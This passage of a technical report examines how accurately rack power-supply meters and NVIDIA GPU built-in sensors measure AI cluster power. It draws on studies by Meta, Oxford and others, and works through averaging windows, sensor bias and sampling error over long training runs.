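Ardestani and colleagues give the most detailed account of PSU accuracy in a large AI cluster, at Meta's 150 MW site. The monitoring system there logs a one-second running average from each PSU's metering chip every few seconds. The averaging smooths out brief changes. If a rack drawing 50 kW dropped to 30 kW for a fifth of a second, the lowest one-second average would be 46 kW. Logging adds a delay that varies with the equipment. In one high-power Open Rack shelf, the controller collects data from its modules only about every ten seconds, according to Advanced Energy (2025). A system that polled the controller every three seconds would often log the same value several times, so its record would look more detailed than it was.

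Meta's engineers considered using power readings to decide when to start and stop their dummy calculations, but this monitoring was too slow. They instead chose software that runs all the time and backs off when the GPUs are busy.

The engineers checked the PSU readings against two sources they considered more accurate. For one rack, they connected an oscilloscope, which records rapid changes in an electrical signal, directly to the incoming supply. They calculated moving averages from its data to compare with the PSU's averages. For groups of racks, they used the sensors on power panels that fed only GPU racks and the cooling racks beside them, and compared the panel reading with the sum of the PSU readings.

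The PSU readings were consistently higher than those of both references. Because the two separate references agreed, the PSUs were probably at fault, although Ardestani and colleagues do not state the accuracy of either reference. They chart the mean errors but give no percentage for the bias in the text.

They suggest that the bias comes from differences in how the instruments average and from a deliberate safety margin in the PSU's design. Averaging could explain only part of a lasting bias, because a running average changes the peaks in a record but barely affects its mean over an hour. Another possible cause is the chip's calculation, whose result Ardestani and colleagues describe as "root mean square" (RMS) power. If the chip multiplies RMS voltage by RMS current without allowing for power factor, its result is too high, by up to 2 percent at the lowest power factor the Open Rack specification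 allows at normal loads. The test did not separate these causes.

### The correction and its limits

Putting an oscilloscope on every rack would be impractical, so the engineers tried to correct the PSU data they already had. They summarized each minute's readings in several ways and compared the results with the panel sensors. The 70th percentile, the value that 70 percent of the readings are at or below, had the smallest error, and Meta adopted it as its standard measure of rack power.

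A reading every three seconds gives 20 per minute, and the 70th percentile is roughly the 14th lowest. Using this value instead of the maximum offsets the PSU's tendency to read high, but only when the load varies. If a rack drew a steady 48 kW and its PSUs read 3 percent high, every reading would be about 49.4 kW, so the 70th percentile would be too, and the full bias would remain.

The engineers' charts compare the PSU figures with the maximum panel readings. That comparison is useful to an operator who needs to know how close a circuit comes to its limit, but estimating compute requires the average power, which determines the energy used. The 70th percentile can be a poor estimate of the average even if the sensor is perfect. Suppose a rack draws 50 kW for 45 seconds of each minute and 30 kW for the other 15. The average is 45 kW, but the 70th percentile is 50 kW, 11 percent too high.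 If the rack instead draws 50 kW for 15 seconds and 30 kW for 45, the average is 35 kW and the 70th percentile is 30 kW, 14 percent too low.

The cooling racks could also affect the comparison. Meta budgets about 3 percent of server power for them, and the panel reading includes their power. Unless the PSU total also included it, a correction fitted to the panel would overestimate the GPU racks' power by up to 3 percent.

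Meta used the corrected readings to evaluate a higher power limit for its GPUs. When engineers ran a benchmark model with each GPU limited to 1,020 watts, instead of the 960 watts originally planned, the 70th percentile of the corrected readings closely matched the rack's power budget. They estimated that the higher limit would improve performance by 2 to 3 percent. An error in the correction would have had limited consequences, because Meta also has software that lowers the GPUs' power when a panel or switchboard approaches its limit.

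Other operators could repeat Meta's method, but the 70th percentile may not work for them. The best percentile depends on how much the PSUs overstate power, how often the operator logs readings, and how the load varies within each minute. Meta developed the correction for GB200 racks and tested it with large training jobs in mind. A cluster that answers users' requests has a different pattern of load, and PSUs from another manufacturer might have a different bias or none, as the IBM result suggests. Even at Meta, a new training program with longer pauses could change the best percentile.

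### Choosing between panel and PSU readings

Panel sensors avoid the PSUs' bias, but they measure several racks at once. One of Meta's panels can supply four GPU racks, with 144 GPUs in total. If the panel reads 150 kW, all four racks may be drawing 37.5 kW each, or three may be drawing 50 kW each while the fourth is off. Both cases use the same energy, but the number of operations could differ because a chip's energy per operation varies with its power level.

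An operator with both kinds of reading can take the total from the panel and use the PSU readings to divide it among the racks. Suppose the PSU readings for four racks are 51, 51, 51 and 43 kW, a total of 196 kW, while the panel reads 190 kW. Multiplying each PSU reading by 190/196 gives 49.4 kW for each of the first three racks and 41.7 kW for the fourth. This works well if all the PSUs overstate power by the same percentage. If one rack's PSUs read 5 percent high and the others' read 2 percent high, the result is still about 2 percent too high for that rack and slightly too low for the others.

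Errors at individual racks affect a site's total much more if all the racks share them. If each of the 2,300 racks had an independent error of 3 percent, the errors would largely cancel, and the total would be accurate to within 0.1 percent. If every rack read 3 percent high, the total would also be 3 percent high. On a combined load of 113 MW, that is 3.4 MW, about as much as 2,500 GPUs and their share of the rack's other equipment use. Comparing some of the PSU readings with better meters would reduce this error, but collecting more readings would not.

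If PSU readings overstate the energy, an upper limit on compute based on them is looser than it could be, but it still holds. Readings that are too low are worse, because the limit could then be too low. An outsider could not count on readings being too high at another site, because the Open Rack specification permits errors in either direction. The 70th percentile could also remove the safety margin, because for some patterns of load it falls below the average.

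### What a rack reading contains besides the GPUs

Even a perfect rack reading would include much more than GPUs. In Meta's racks, the largest other load is the switch chips that link the GPUs to one another, at about 9.4 kW in the planning figures. The reading also covers processors, network cards, fans, memory, solid-state drives, optical modules that convert electrical signals to light, and losses in the PSUs and in the voltage regulators, which lower the supply voltage to the level that chips need.

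Rack meters differ in how much cooling power they include. Meta's liquid-cooling equipment stands in separate racks, while many air-cooled servers have all their fans inside, where a rack meter counts them.

The EPFL measurements show why an outsider can't simply multiply a rack reading by a fixed GPU share. In 2024, Richart and colleagues ran the test with the GPUs limited to three different power levels. If the 320 GPUs drew as much as each limit allowed, the remaining power was nearly constant:

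| Limit per GPU | PDU reading | Maximum GPU power | Remainder | GPU share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 700 W | 274 kW | 224 kW | 50 kW | 82 percent |
| 500 W | 212 kW | 160 kW | 52 kW | 75 percent |
| 350 W | 167 kW | 112 kW | 55 kW | 67 percent |

The GPUs may have drawn less than their limit, in which case their true share was smaller. Either way, the servers' other parts, the network and the storage used roughly as much power when the GPUs were slowed down as when they ran at full power. An outsider who assumed that the GPUs' share was 82 percent in the 350-watt run would overestimate their energy by more than a fifth.

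Operators usually read GPU power from the GPUs themselves and use the rack meter as a check. *Power-Flexible AI Data Centers* (2026) describes a trial of software that adjusts an AI cluster's power use to help the grid. The researchers read GPU power about once a second with nvidia-smi and used a model to estimate the power of the processors, network and storage. They checked the GPU readings and fitted the model using rack meter data, which the cloud company Nebius supplied at 20-second and one-minute intervals.

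## How does a GPU measure its own power, and what does the reading miss?

The sensor on a GPU board measures only the power used by the GPU, its memory and the voltage regulators that supply them, so operators don't have to estimate the GPUs' share of a rack's power. NVIDIA has built these sensors into most of its GPUs for more than a decade, and a large data center that uses them usually has one for every GPU.

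NVIDIA has published little about how the sensors work. The most detailed public account is *Part-Time Power Measurements* (Yang, Adámek and Armour, 2023). The three Oxford researchers took several GPUs apart and tested more than 70, from 12 generations of chip design. They also reviewed seven earlier studies of GPU energy use that relied on the built-in sensor. Five gave no details of how they measured, and the other two assumed the readings were evenly spaced samples. Whenever these studies gave an error margin, it was the ±5 watts in NVIDIA's documentation.

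### From the resistor to the log

The sensor measures current with shunt resistors, which sit in the supply line and have a very low, known resistance. The voltage drop across a resistor is proportional to the current, so a chip can measure the drop and calculate the current. Yang and colleagues describe the circuit board of a GeForce RTX 2060 Super, a graphics card for gaming PCs, whose resistors are 5 milliohms each. If 20 amperes flow through one of them, the voltage falls by 0.1 volts. Multiplying the current by the supply voltage of 12 volts gives 240 watts. The resistors come before the voltage regulators, so the reading includes the regulators' losses.

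If a resistor's true resistance is 5 percent below its nominal value, the voltage drop across it and the power reading are both 5 percent too low at every load. Hobbyists exploit this to push GPUs beyond their rated power. They bridge the resistors with a conductor, so the sensor registers less current and the GPU draws more power before reaching its limit. Ordinary resistor errors should shift the limit in the same way. A GPU with a 700-watt limit and a sensor that reads 5 percent low would draw about 737 watts at its limit.

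Yang and colleagues found shunt resistors and current-monitoring chips on GPUs from NVIDIA's Kepler generation onward, but not on the older Fermi cards or on some cheaper models. According to an NVIDIA patent they cite, older and cheaper models estimate their power from the activity of the chip's circuits.

NVML, nvidia-smi and DCGM all get their values from this sensor through the GPU's driver, so they cannot serve as checks on one another.

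### The readings on offer

DCGM gives a number to each quantity it can record. NVIDIA's *Field Identifiers*, the catalog of these numbers, lists three for measured power and energy:

| Field | Current name | Older name | Description |
|---|---|---|---|
| 155 | `DCGM_FI_DEV_BOARD_POWER_WATTS` | `DCGM_FI_DEV_POWER_USAGE` | Power in watts |
| 156 | `DCGM_FI_DEV_TOTAL_ENERGY_CONSUMPTION` | Same | Energy in millijoules since the driver was last reloaded |
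| 157 | `DCGM_FI_DEV_BOARD_POWER_RAW_WATTS` | `DCGM_FI_DEV_POWER_USAGE_INSTANT` | Instantaneous power in watts |

The older names appear in a previous edition of NVIDIA's *Field Identifiers*. The field numbers did not change, so an operator can match old logs to new ones. None of the three entries gives an accuracy or an update rate, and according to the catalog, some GPUs do not support every field.

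An operator can query `power.draw`, `power.draw.average` or `power.draw.instant` in nvidia-smi. NVIDIA added the last two in spring 2023. Its documentation at the time described `power.draw` as a one-second average on GPUs of the Ampere generation or newer, and as an instantaneous value on older ones. The documentation listed the accuracy as ±5 watts for the entire board.

The energy counter keeps a running total that resets when the driver reloads. According to NVIDIA's nvidia-smi manual, the driver on Linux unloads when no program is using the GPU, unless the operator turns on persistence mode. Without persistence mode, a log could miss the energy used between the last reading and the reload. NVIDIA's description of the counter does not include how the GPU calculates the total. If the GPU adds up its own power readings, the total has the same gaps.

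### Working out what each reading averages

To find out how the power readings work, Yang and colleagues wrote a program that makes a GPU alternate between high and low power at regular intervals, in a square wave. In the high phase, the GPU performs a long chain of multiplications and additions, each of which needs the result of the one before. The running time is proportional to the length of the chain, so the researchers could set the duration of the phase precisely. In the low phase, the program sleeps. The researchers adjusted the power level of the high phase by choosing what fraction of the GPU's processing units to use.

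The researchers had physical access to about 20 GPUs, and on these they compared the sensor with an external meter that sits between the power supply and the GPU. The meter has its own shunt resistors and also measures most of the power the GPU draws through its motherboard slot. The meter manufacturer's software records ten readings a second, but the researchers wrote a logging program that records 5,000.

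They first measured the update period, the time between changes in the reported value. While the load switched on a 20-millisecond cycle, they queried nvidia-smi at short intervals, and the reading stayed the same for several queries in a row. The median length of these constant stretches was 20 milliseconds on a V100, a data center GPU of the Volta generation, and 101 milliseconds on an A100 from the Ampere generation.

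Next they set the square wave's cycle equal to the update period. If each reading averages the whole period, it includes one full high phase and one low phase, so the reported power should be flat and halfway between the two levels. An RTX 3090 gaming card behaved this way. On the A100, the reported power swung through many values between the two levels. Readings taken at a single moment would have shown only the high or the low level, and averages over the whole period would have stayed flat, so the researchers concluded that each A100 reading averages only part of the update period.

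The A100's reading swung because the load's cycle and the GPU's update cycle were not exactly equal. Suppose the load repeats every 101 milliseconds and the GPU updates its reading every 100. Each update comes one millisecond earlier in the load's cycle than the last, so the period being averaged shifts gradually through the high phase and then the low one. The reported power would rise and fall over about ten seconds, although the GPU's actual power pattern never changed.

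To find how much time each reading averages, the researchers simulated the sensor. They used the external meter's record to calculate what nvidia-smi would have reported if each value averaged, say, the last 50 milliseconds before the update. An optimization program then adjusted this window until the shape of the simulated curve matched the curve nvidia-smi actually reported as closely as possible. On the A100, the best match was a 25-millisecond window.

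The researchers repeated the timing test 32 times for each of six load cycles, and the A100 results had a standard deviation of about 3 milliseconds. Replacing the external meter's record with an ideal square wave gave nearly the same results, so the test needs only software. The researchers could therefore run it on GPUs they had no physical access to, including H100s and A100s at a cloud provider.

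### Results by GPU generation

The researchers also ran a load that switched on once and stayed on for several seconds. The instantaneous reading usually reached the new level at the next update, while the one-second average climbed steadily for a second. On the old Kepler and Maxwell GPUs, the reading rose along a curve, like the voltage of a charging capacitor, so no averaging window could describe it.

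| GPU | Reading | Update period | Averaging window | Share of time covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pascal and Volta generations (P100, V100) | Power | 20 ms | 10 ms | 50 percent |
| Turing generation | Power | 100 ms | 100 ms | All |
| A100 | Power, with every driver version | 100 ms | 25 ms | 25 percent |
| Other Ampere GPUs and Ada generation (RTX 3090, RTX 4090) | Instantaneous | 100 ms | 100 ms | All |
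| Other Ampere GPUs and Ada generation | Default and one-second average | 100 ms | 1,000 ms | All |
| H100 | Instantaneous | 100 ms | 25 ms | 25 percent |
| H100 | Default and one-second average | 100 ms | 1,000 ms | Uncertain |

The abstract of the Oxford study applies the 25 percent figure to both the A100 and the H100. On the H100, the figure holds only for the instantaneous option, and the default command returns a one-second average instead. That average may still have gaps. Yang and colleagues describe it elsewhere as a running average of the instantaneous reading. If so, it combines ten 25-millisecond windows and covers only a quarter of each second. A reading that climbs for one second after a load starts is consistent with either this or an average of the whole second.

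The averaging window for the default power reading has also changed over time. On Ampere and Ada GPUs other than the A100, `power.draw` gave a one-second average before March 2023, a 100-millisecond average under driver version 530, and a one-second average again afterward. Two logs from the same GPU could therefore show different power peaks for the same job, so anyone comparing them would need to know the driver versions.

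A 25 percent window matters most when the load repeats in step with the updates. Suppose an A100 draws 400 watts for 25 milliseconds and 100 watts for the next 75, over and over. Its true average is 175 watts, but the reading could be anywhere from 100 to 400, depending on which part of the cycle falls inside the window. The GPU starts its measuring cycle when it boots, so a user cannot line the window up with the program. In one of the Oxford tests, four runs of a 325-millisecond program on an A100 gave readings from 80 to 200 watts.

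### Error in the power value

At constant power, the timing of the readings does not matter, so any remaining error comes from the sensor itself. Yang and colleagues held each GPU at several power levels, from idle to full load, and compared nvidia-smi with the external meter. On an RTX 3090, the readings plotted against the meter's fell almost exactly on a straight line, but its slope was not 1, so the error was a percentage of the power rather than the fixed ±5 watts that NVIDIA documented. In most cases the error was within ±5 percent.

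The two margins are equal at 100 watts. Below that, the measured margin is smaller than the documented one, but at an H100's 700 watts, 5 percent is 35 watts, seven times the documented 5 watts. Yang and colleagues attribute the error to the resistors, whose manufacturers specify tolerance in percent. The team found no pattern by GPU model or manufacturer.

Some of the measured error could come from the external meter, which is rated accurate to ±0.5 amperes and ±0.1 volts. On a cable carrying 12.5 amperes at 12 volts, these errors could add up to almost 5 percent, about as much as the error the researchers found in the GPUs. The meter also leaves out the slot's 3.3-volt supply, which can provide up to 10 watts. But a meter error would affect every GPU in a similar way, and the slopes differed from one GPU to the next, so those differences are probably real, though any error the GPUs share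 could come from the meter.

On each GPU, the sensor reading has a nearly straight-line relationship to actual power, so it tracks changes on that GPU well. If a new version of a program lowers the reading by 10 percent, it almost certainly uses less power. Comparing two GPUs is riskier. If one sensor reads 4 percent high and the other 4 percent low, two GPUs drawing equal power would appear to differ by about 8 percent.

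As with rack readings, the errors would largely cancel in a large cluster's total if they were independent, but Yang and colleagues caution that this is not guaranteed. Both GPUs in their later energy tests read low, the RTX 3090 by about 4.6 percent and the A100 by 5.4 percent, slightly more than a 5 percent safety margin would have covered.

### Error in the energy of a program

To calculate a program's energy use, a user normally runs it once, records the power during the run, and adds up the readings. Yang and colleagues tested how large the error from this method can be, again using the square-wave load and varying the number of repetitions. They ran each test 32 times with a random pause between runs.

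The RTX 3090's instantaneous power reading leaves no gaps, but a few repetitions still gave an energy total that was far too low. This happened because the card took about a quarter of a second to reach full power, and the readings lagged behind the real power by another tenth of a second. With more repetitions, the average error settled at about −5 percent, which is the sensor's own error. The researchers reached that level with fewer repetitions by discarding the first 250 milliseconds and moving the readings 100 milliseconds earlier. When they used the one-second average instead of the instantaneous reading, they had to discard the first 1.25 seconds.

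On the A100, repeating the program was not enough to get consistent readings. When one repetition took 100 milliseconds, every update fell at about the same point in the program, so the window covered the same quarter of it each time. The error varied from run to run with a standard deviation of up to 30 percent. The researchers reduced this variation by adding short pauses. In one version, they ran 64 repetitions and paused for 25 milliseconds after every 16, so each group of 16 started a quarter of a cycle later than the one before. The windows then covered all four quarters of the program, and the standard deviation fell below 5 percent.

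From these tests they drew up a procedure:

- Run the program 32 times in a row, or for at least five seconds.
- If the GPU's window is shorter than its update period, add eight short pauses, evenly spaced.
- Repeat the whole measurement four times, with a random delay before each.
- Discard the readings from the time the power was still rising, and shift the rest to match the GPU's activity.

The researchers tested the procedure on nine ordinary programs, including matrix multiplication, image compression, a financial model, and two networks that recognize images or objects. They measured each with the RTX 3090's instantaneous reading, its one-second average, and the A100's 25-millisecond window. A single run with no corrections gave an average energy error of 39.27 percent, and the worst cases reached about 70 percent. The procedure reduced the average error to 4.89 percent.

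Nearly all the remaining error came from each GPU's sensor being off by a fixed percentage. When the researchers corrected for this using the slope and offset they had measured against the external meter, the error fell almost to zero. An operator would have to connect a reference meter to every GPU to do the same, because the sensor error differs between GPUs.

The 39 percent figure describes a single run of a test program, so applying it to a whole data center would exaggerate the problem. A training job repeats similar steps for weeks, which has some of the same effect as the researchers' repetitions, but whether the gaps average out depends on how the steps line up with the sensor's cycle.

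### The GH200's combined reading

NVIDIA's GH200 puts a GPU of the H100's generation and a 72-core Arm-based CPU in the same package. Yang and colleagues tested one and found that the instantaneous power reading was always higher than the one-second average, even under a steady load, when the two should have agreed.

They ran a load on the CPU alone, then on the GPU alone, then on both. The one-second average followed the GPU's load. The instantaneous reading rose with either load, so it covers the GPU, the CPU and probably the memory. An operator who took the instantaneous reading for GPU power would count the CPU's electricity as the GPU's.

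The GH200 averages power over shorter windows than the H100 does. Its GPU and processor power readings both update every 100 milliseconds, but the GPU's reading averages only the last 20 milliseconds and the processor's only the last 10. The readings therefore miss 80 percent of the GPU's time and 90 percent of the processor's. A separate set of sensors reports an average every 50 milliseconds for different parts of the GH200. Those readings were strangely flat, with sudden jumps of more than 100 watts, a pattern the researchers could not explain.

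### A faster external meter

van der Vlugt, Oostrum and colleagues (2025), in *PowerSensor3*, describe an external meter that takes 20,000 readings a second, four times as many as the Oxford researchers recorded. Its design is open, and the components cost less than 100 euros. It detects current by its magnetic field, which avoids putting a resistor in the line, and it measures all of a card's supply lines, including the 3.3-volt line that the Oxford meter left out.

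A single reading from the module for the main power cable could be wrong by as much as 5 watts. Much of the error is random, so averaging reduces it. In a laboratory test of one module, the random error was about 0.7 watts at full speed and 0.1 watts when the researchers averaged 40 readings at a time. Over 50 hours, the module's average reading under a constant load varied by no more than 0.09 watts in either direction.

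The researchers used it to check an RTX 4000 Ada, a workstation GPU, with a program that ran for about two seconds. Power jumped to about 95 watts, then rose to about 120 as the clock sped up. It dipped briefly whenever one batch of work ended and the next began. NVML's instantaneous reading followed the overall trend reasonably well but missed the dips. The one-second average responded far too slowly to measure the energy of such a short program.

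Missing the dips probably does not distort the energy total on this GPU. GPUs of its generation average power over the full 100 milliseconds between updates, so a dip lowers the average even though it never appears in the graph. On an H100, a dip that falls between two measurement windows would not affect the instantaneous reading.

Slow readings also make experiments take longer. Van der Vlugt and colleagues tested 5,120 configurations of a signal-processing program to find the fastest and most efficient one. This took 2,274 seconds with the external meter. They estimate that it would have taken about 7,394 seconds with the built-in sensor, because each configuration would have had to keep running until the sensor had produced enough readings.

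### Errors from the software that collects the readings

The program that requests the readings can introduce an error even if the sensor works well. *Guidelines for the Quality Assessment of Energy-Aware NAS Benchmarks* (Kocher, Wassermann and colleagues, 2025) examines a benchmark that predicts the energy needed to train a neural network of a given design. The benchmark's published code collects power readings by calling nvidia-smi ten times a second. The researchers trained 500 networks on one H100 and compared the results with those from a calibrated power analyzer on the server's power supply units.

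The researchers calculated the energy used in each epoch, which is one pass through the training data. The correlation between nvidia-smi and the analyzer was only 0.64, where 1 would mean a perfect linear relationship. In 39 percent of the epochs, the code collected ten readings or fewer, although an epoch lasted about 12 seconds and should have produced over 100. These epochs appeared to use little power. When the researchers excluded them, the correlation rose to 0.95.

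In a smaller test of 20 networks, the researchers called NVML directly instead of going through nvidia-smi. No readings were missing, and the correlation was 0.99. They traced the fault to nvidia-smi but did not find the cause. They believe the benchmark's creators used NVML for their original data, so the fault may affect only people who collect new data with the published code.

For complete training runs, both tools had a correlation of 0.99 with the analyzer, but nvidia-smi read lower. The median run used 67 watt-hours, and the median difference was 8.3 watt-hours, or about 12 percent. A high correlation does not rule out this kind of error, because a reading that is always 12 percent low still rises and falls in proportion to the true value.

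That difference also includes any error in the researchers' estimate of how much power the rest of the server used. The analyzer measured the whole server, so they subtracted the power used by the processors and memory, plus a constant 811 watts for everything else. Their tests put this remainder between 783 watts when the server was idle and 941 watts under a stress test. If a typical run lasted about 20 minutes, based on roughly 108 epochs of 12 seconds, 8.3 watt-hours is an average of about 25 watts. A remainder of 836 watts instead of 811 would account for the whole difference.

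nvidia-smi can also log some activity data late. In *Leveraging NVML GPM for NVIDIA GPU Monitoring*, Wassermann, Dollenbacher and colleagues (2026) at RWTH Aachen University tested some newer activity measures that the tool can display. With 90 seconds between readings, a data transfer appeared one line late in the log, a delay of 90 seconds. They observed this for activity data, not power. A similar delay in a power log would barely change the monthly total but would make it harder to match the power to a particular job.

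### Using the energy counter in a working cluster

Infrequent logging adds to the gaps in the sensor's coverage, as it can with PSU readings. An H100's instantaneous reading covers 25 milliseconds, so logging it once a second covers only 2.5 percent of the time. Logging a one-second average once a minute covers at most 1.7 percent.

The energy counter offers a way around this because it keeps a running total. Wassermann and colleagues monitored 52 servers with four H100s each for four weeks during ordinary research use. They read the counter once a minute and calculated power from the increase. If the counter rose by 30,000 joules in a minute, the GPU's average power was 500 watts.

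The researchers call the counter "continuously integrated", which suggests that it has no gaps. They did not compare it with an external power meter, so their data cannot show whether it includes the 75 milliseconds between the H100's windows, or how accurate it is. The percentage error of the resistors probably affects the counter too, since the GPU has to calculate energy from a current measurement.

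They used the data to find out which measure of activity best predicts power. The GPU utilization shown in nvidia-smi was the worst predictor, with a correlation of 0.79. NVIDIA's manual defines it as the percentage of time in which at least one program was running on the GPU, so a program that uses a small part of the chip can produce a reading of 100 percent. The share of the GPU's processing units in use, which NVML can report on the H100 and later GPUs, had a correlation of 0.95 with power. A power reading is therefore a better guide to how much of the chip was active than to whether the chip was busy.

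### Blackwell and AMD GPUs

None of these tests covered Blackwell (the generation of the GB200s at Meta's site) or any newer NVIDIA design. The window has changed from 10 milliseconds on the V100 to 25 on the A100 and 20 on the GH200, so the older results are a poor guide to newer GPUs. An operator could measure the window on a new GPU with the square-wave program alone, but would still need an external meter to find the percentage error.

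Like the GH200, the GB200 combines GPUs with an Arm-based processor. An operator would need to repeat the test on the GB200, loading the processor and GPUs separately, before relying on its instantaneous reading.

AMD's GPUs offer similar readings. AMD's *List of Available Metrics* includes current power, average power and accumulated energy. The power figures are for the whole socket. A guest virtual machine can't access them, so a customer who rents one from a cloud company could not read them directly.

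van der Vlugt and colleagues tested one AMD GPU, a Radeon Pro W7700 workstation card with a 150-watt limit. Its built-in reading closely matched their external meter, even during the first moments of the program, when the power jumped to the limit, fell sharply and climbed again. AMD's older and newer software gave identical results. The researchers present the match as a graph and give no percentage error, and one workstation card says little about the much larger chips that AMD sells for data centers.

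They also found only a few earlier studies of AMD's sensors. One reported that the Radeon HD 7970, an older gaming card, estimates part of its power every millisecond instead of measuring it. Another read the power of an MI250X, a data center GPU, every 10 milliseconds but did not establish how often the value changes.

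## Do the missed intervals matter over a training run that lasts months?

An H100's instantaneous power reading averages 25 of every 100 milliseconds. An operator who adds up these readings to get energy assumes that the GPU drew the same average power during the 75 milliseconds the sensor missed. That assumption can be badly wrong for a single reading, because the window may catch too much of the GPU's high-power time or too little. This sampling error shrinks as readings accumulate over a long run, but bias, such as the error from an inaccurate resistor, remains the same percentage however long the run lasts.

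### Averaging over many windows

Suppose a GPU spends half its time computing at 700 watts and half exchanging results at 200 watts, for an average of 450 watts. Every window that falls within one phase gives a reading 250 watts too high or too low, so the readings have a standard deviation of 250 watts. If the windows fall at random moments, the high and low readings partly cancel, and the typical error of the average of n readings is:

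250 W ÷ √n

The sensor completes ten windows a second. After a minute it has completed 600, and the error in the average power is about 10 watts, or 2.3 percent. After an hour it has completed 36,000, and the error is 1.3 watts, or 0.3 percent. A 90-day run has 78 million windows, which reduces the error to 0.006 percent. In each case, the true average lies within the stated error about two times in three, and within twice that error about 19 times in 20.

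Real GPUs often vary less than the one in this example. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026), a study of how training loads affect the grid, puts an H100's power at about 100 watts when idle and 700 at its peak, with computing taking up 80 percent of each step. Those figures imply an average power of 580 watts and an error of 1.7 percent after a minute. Meta's dummy calculations reduce the variation further. If they kept a GPU between 800 and 1,000 watts, and its sensor worked like the H100's, the error after a minute would be less than half a percent.

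The formula also overstates the error when each phase lasts much longer than 100 milliseconds, because the windows are evenly spaced, not random. A one-second training step always contains ten windows, and only those close to a change in power can distort the average. If each step starts at a random point in the sensor's cycle, the error after a minute is about 0.6 percent or less.

### When the load keeps time with the sensor

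The Oxford tests on the A100 showed that more readings do not help if the load repeats in time with the sensor. If the 700-watt and 200-watt phases lasted 50 milliseconds each, a sensor whose window always fell inside the high phase would read 700 watts every time, and the average after three months would still be 56 percent too high. *Fine-Grained Power and Energy Attribution on AMD GPU/APU-Based Exascale Nodes* (2026) describes the general problem, called aliasing, as what happens when a sensor updates too slowly for the load's period of activity.

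Training steps are much longer than the sensor's cycle. The grid study puts them at one to ten seconds, and *Do Co-Located AI Training Jobs Synchronize?* (2026) at seconds to tens of seconds. *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025) cites grid disturbance reports that link AI data centers to oscillations of about one cycle per second. A step therefore spans from ten sensor updates to several hundred.

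Long steps limit the error even if their timing matches the sensor's exactly. When a step has one high-power phase, windows 100 milliseconds apart can misstate the length of that phase by at most 75 milliseconds. Suppose a one-second step draws 700 watts for 525 milliseconds and 200 watts for the rest, for a true average of 462.5 watts. Depending on the alignment, either five or six of the ten windows can fall in the high phase, which would give an average of 450 watts or 500 watts, the latter 8 percent too high. In a ten-second step, the same 75 milliseconds would change the average by less than 1 percent.

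A perfect match is also unlikely to last. If the training step differed from an exact multiple of the sensor's update period by only one millisecond, the windows would drift through every position in the sensor's cycle within 100 steps. To stay within 10 milliseconds of the same alignment for 90 days, the step would have to match a multiple of the update period to about one part in a billion.

*Do Co-Located AI Training Jobs Synchronize?* describes steps as nearly identical for the whole run, but real steps vary too much to stay aligned with the sensor's windows. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, cite production data in which temperature alone changed throughput by 1 to 2 percent over a day. One percent of a one-second step is 10 milliseconds, enough to move the windows through the full cycle in ten steps. A slow GPU or a congested network link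 can delay steps much more, because every GPU waits for the slowest. Kimpson, Baker and Graham also vary each step's length at random in their simulations by about 10 percent, or 100 milliseconds on a one-second step. That would break the alignment almost immediately, though the 10 percent is a modeling assumption, not a measurement.

Errors from faster changes within a step are harder to rule out. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) reports that the high-power phase can contain fluctuations at 5 to 30 cycles per second, a range that includes the sensor's rate of ten readings per second. A fluctuation of 50 watts in either direction at ten cycles per second could shift a 25-millisecond reading by up to 45 watts. If the fluctuation restarts with each training step, its alignment with the sensor would change as the step length varies, and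 the error would average out over many steps.

Meters farther from the chip capture these fast changes poorly. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (2026) explains that a GPU can change its power draw within microseconds, but its power supply holds the input current steady for one or two AC cycles. Changes at the facility level therefore take roughly 50 milliseconds or more.

Averaging over many GPUs also reduces the error in large clusters, because each GPU's sensor starts its cycle when the GPU boots. In synchronous training, all the GPUs do similar work at nearly the same time, but their sensors' windows fall at different points in that work. In the worst case above, where the load alternates every 50 milliseconds, individual sensors would read anything from 200 to 700 watts, with a standard deviation of about 204. Averaging over 10,000 GPUs with independent start times would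 reduce the error to 2 watts, or 0.5 percent. If the eight GPUs in each server started their sensors together, the cluster would have only 1,250 independent start times, and the error would be 1.3 percent. A longer run would not reduce either figure, because each sensor's error would stay the same.

### Bias across thousands of GPUs

As with rack readings, independent sensor errors largely cancel in a cluster's total. If each GPU's error is equally likely to be anywhere within ±5 percent, the typical error is 2.9 percent for one GPU and only 0.03 percent for the total of 10,000. Any error that the GPUs have in common remains:

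error of the total = √(b² + s²/N)

Here b is the shared error, s is the typical independent error of one GPU, and N is the number of GPUs. With b at 2 percent and s at 2.9 percent, the total is off by 2 percent for both 10,000 GPUs and a million.

At an average of 450 watts, 10,000 GPUs use 9.7 GWh in 90 days. Errors that are independent from GPU to GPU would change that total by about 3 MWh, whereas a 5 percent error shared by all of them would change it by 486 MWh. Yang and colleagues estimate that a 30-watt error per GPU would add $1 million a year to the electricity cost of a data center with 10,000 GPUs. That estimate assumes every sensor is wrong in the same direction. If the errors were independent, the added cost would be closer to $10,000 a year.

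There is little evidence on whether GPUs share a bias. Both cards in the Oxford team's energy tests read low, by 4.5 to 5.4 percent, but two independent errors would have the same sign half the time. The lack of any pattern by model or manufacturer counts against a bias specific to one model, but not against one common to every model. An error in the external meter would also look like a bias common to every model.

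Kocher and colleagues also found that nvidia-smi read low on a different server with a different meter. When four H100s did the training instead of one, the median energy roughly doubled, from 67 to 132 watt-hours, but the median shortfall rose by less than half, from 8.3 to 12.2 watt-hours. If nvidia-smi had simply missed a fixed percentage of the energy, the shortfall would have roughly doubled too, so part of it probably came from something else, such as the allowance for the rest of the server.

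GPU sensors could share a bias for the same reason that instrument transformers can, because a manufacturer might fit thousands of boards with resistors from one production batch. An operator could measure the shared error to within about 0.3 percent by checking 100 randomly chosen GPUs against an accurate meter, provided the meter's own error was smaller than that.

### Gaps between log entries

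An operator who logs one 25-millisecond reading a minute covers 0.04 percent of the time. The averaging formula still applies, with 1,440 readings a day instead of 864,000. For the GPU that alternates between 200 and 700 watts, the typical errors are:

| Length of run | Every window | One window a minute |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.3 percent | 7 percent |
| 1 day | 0.06 percent | 1.5 percent |
| 90 days | 0.006 percent | 0.15 percent |

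The sampling error depends mainly on the number of readings rather than the share of time they cover, much as an opinion poll's accuracy depends mainly on the number of respondents rather than the size of the country. Even with 0.04 percent coverage, the sampling error after 90 days is far smaller than a typical resistor error.

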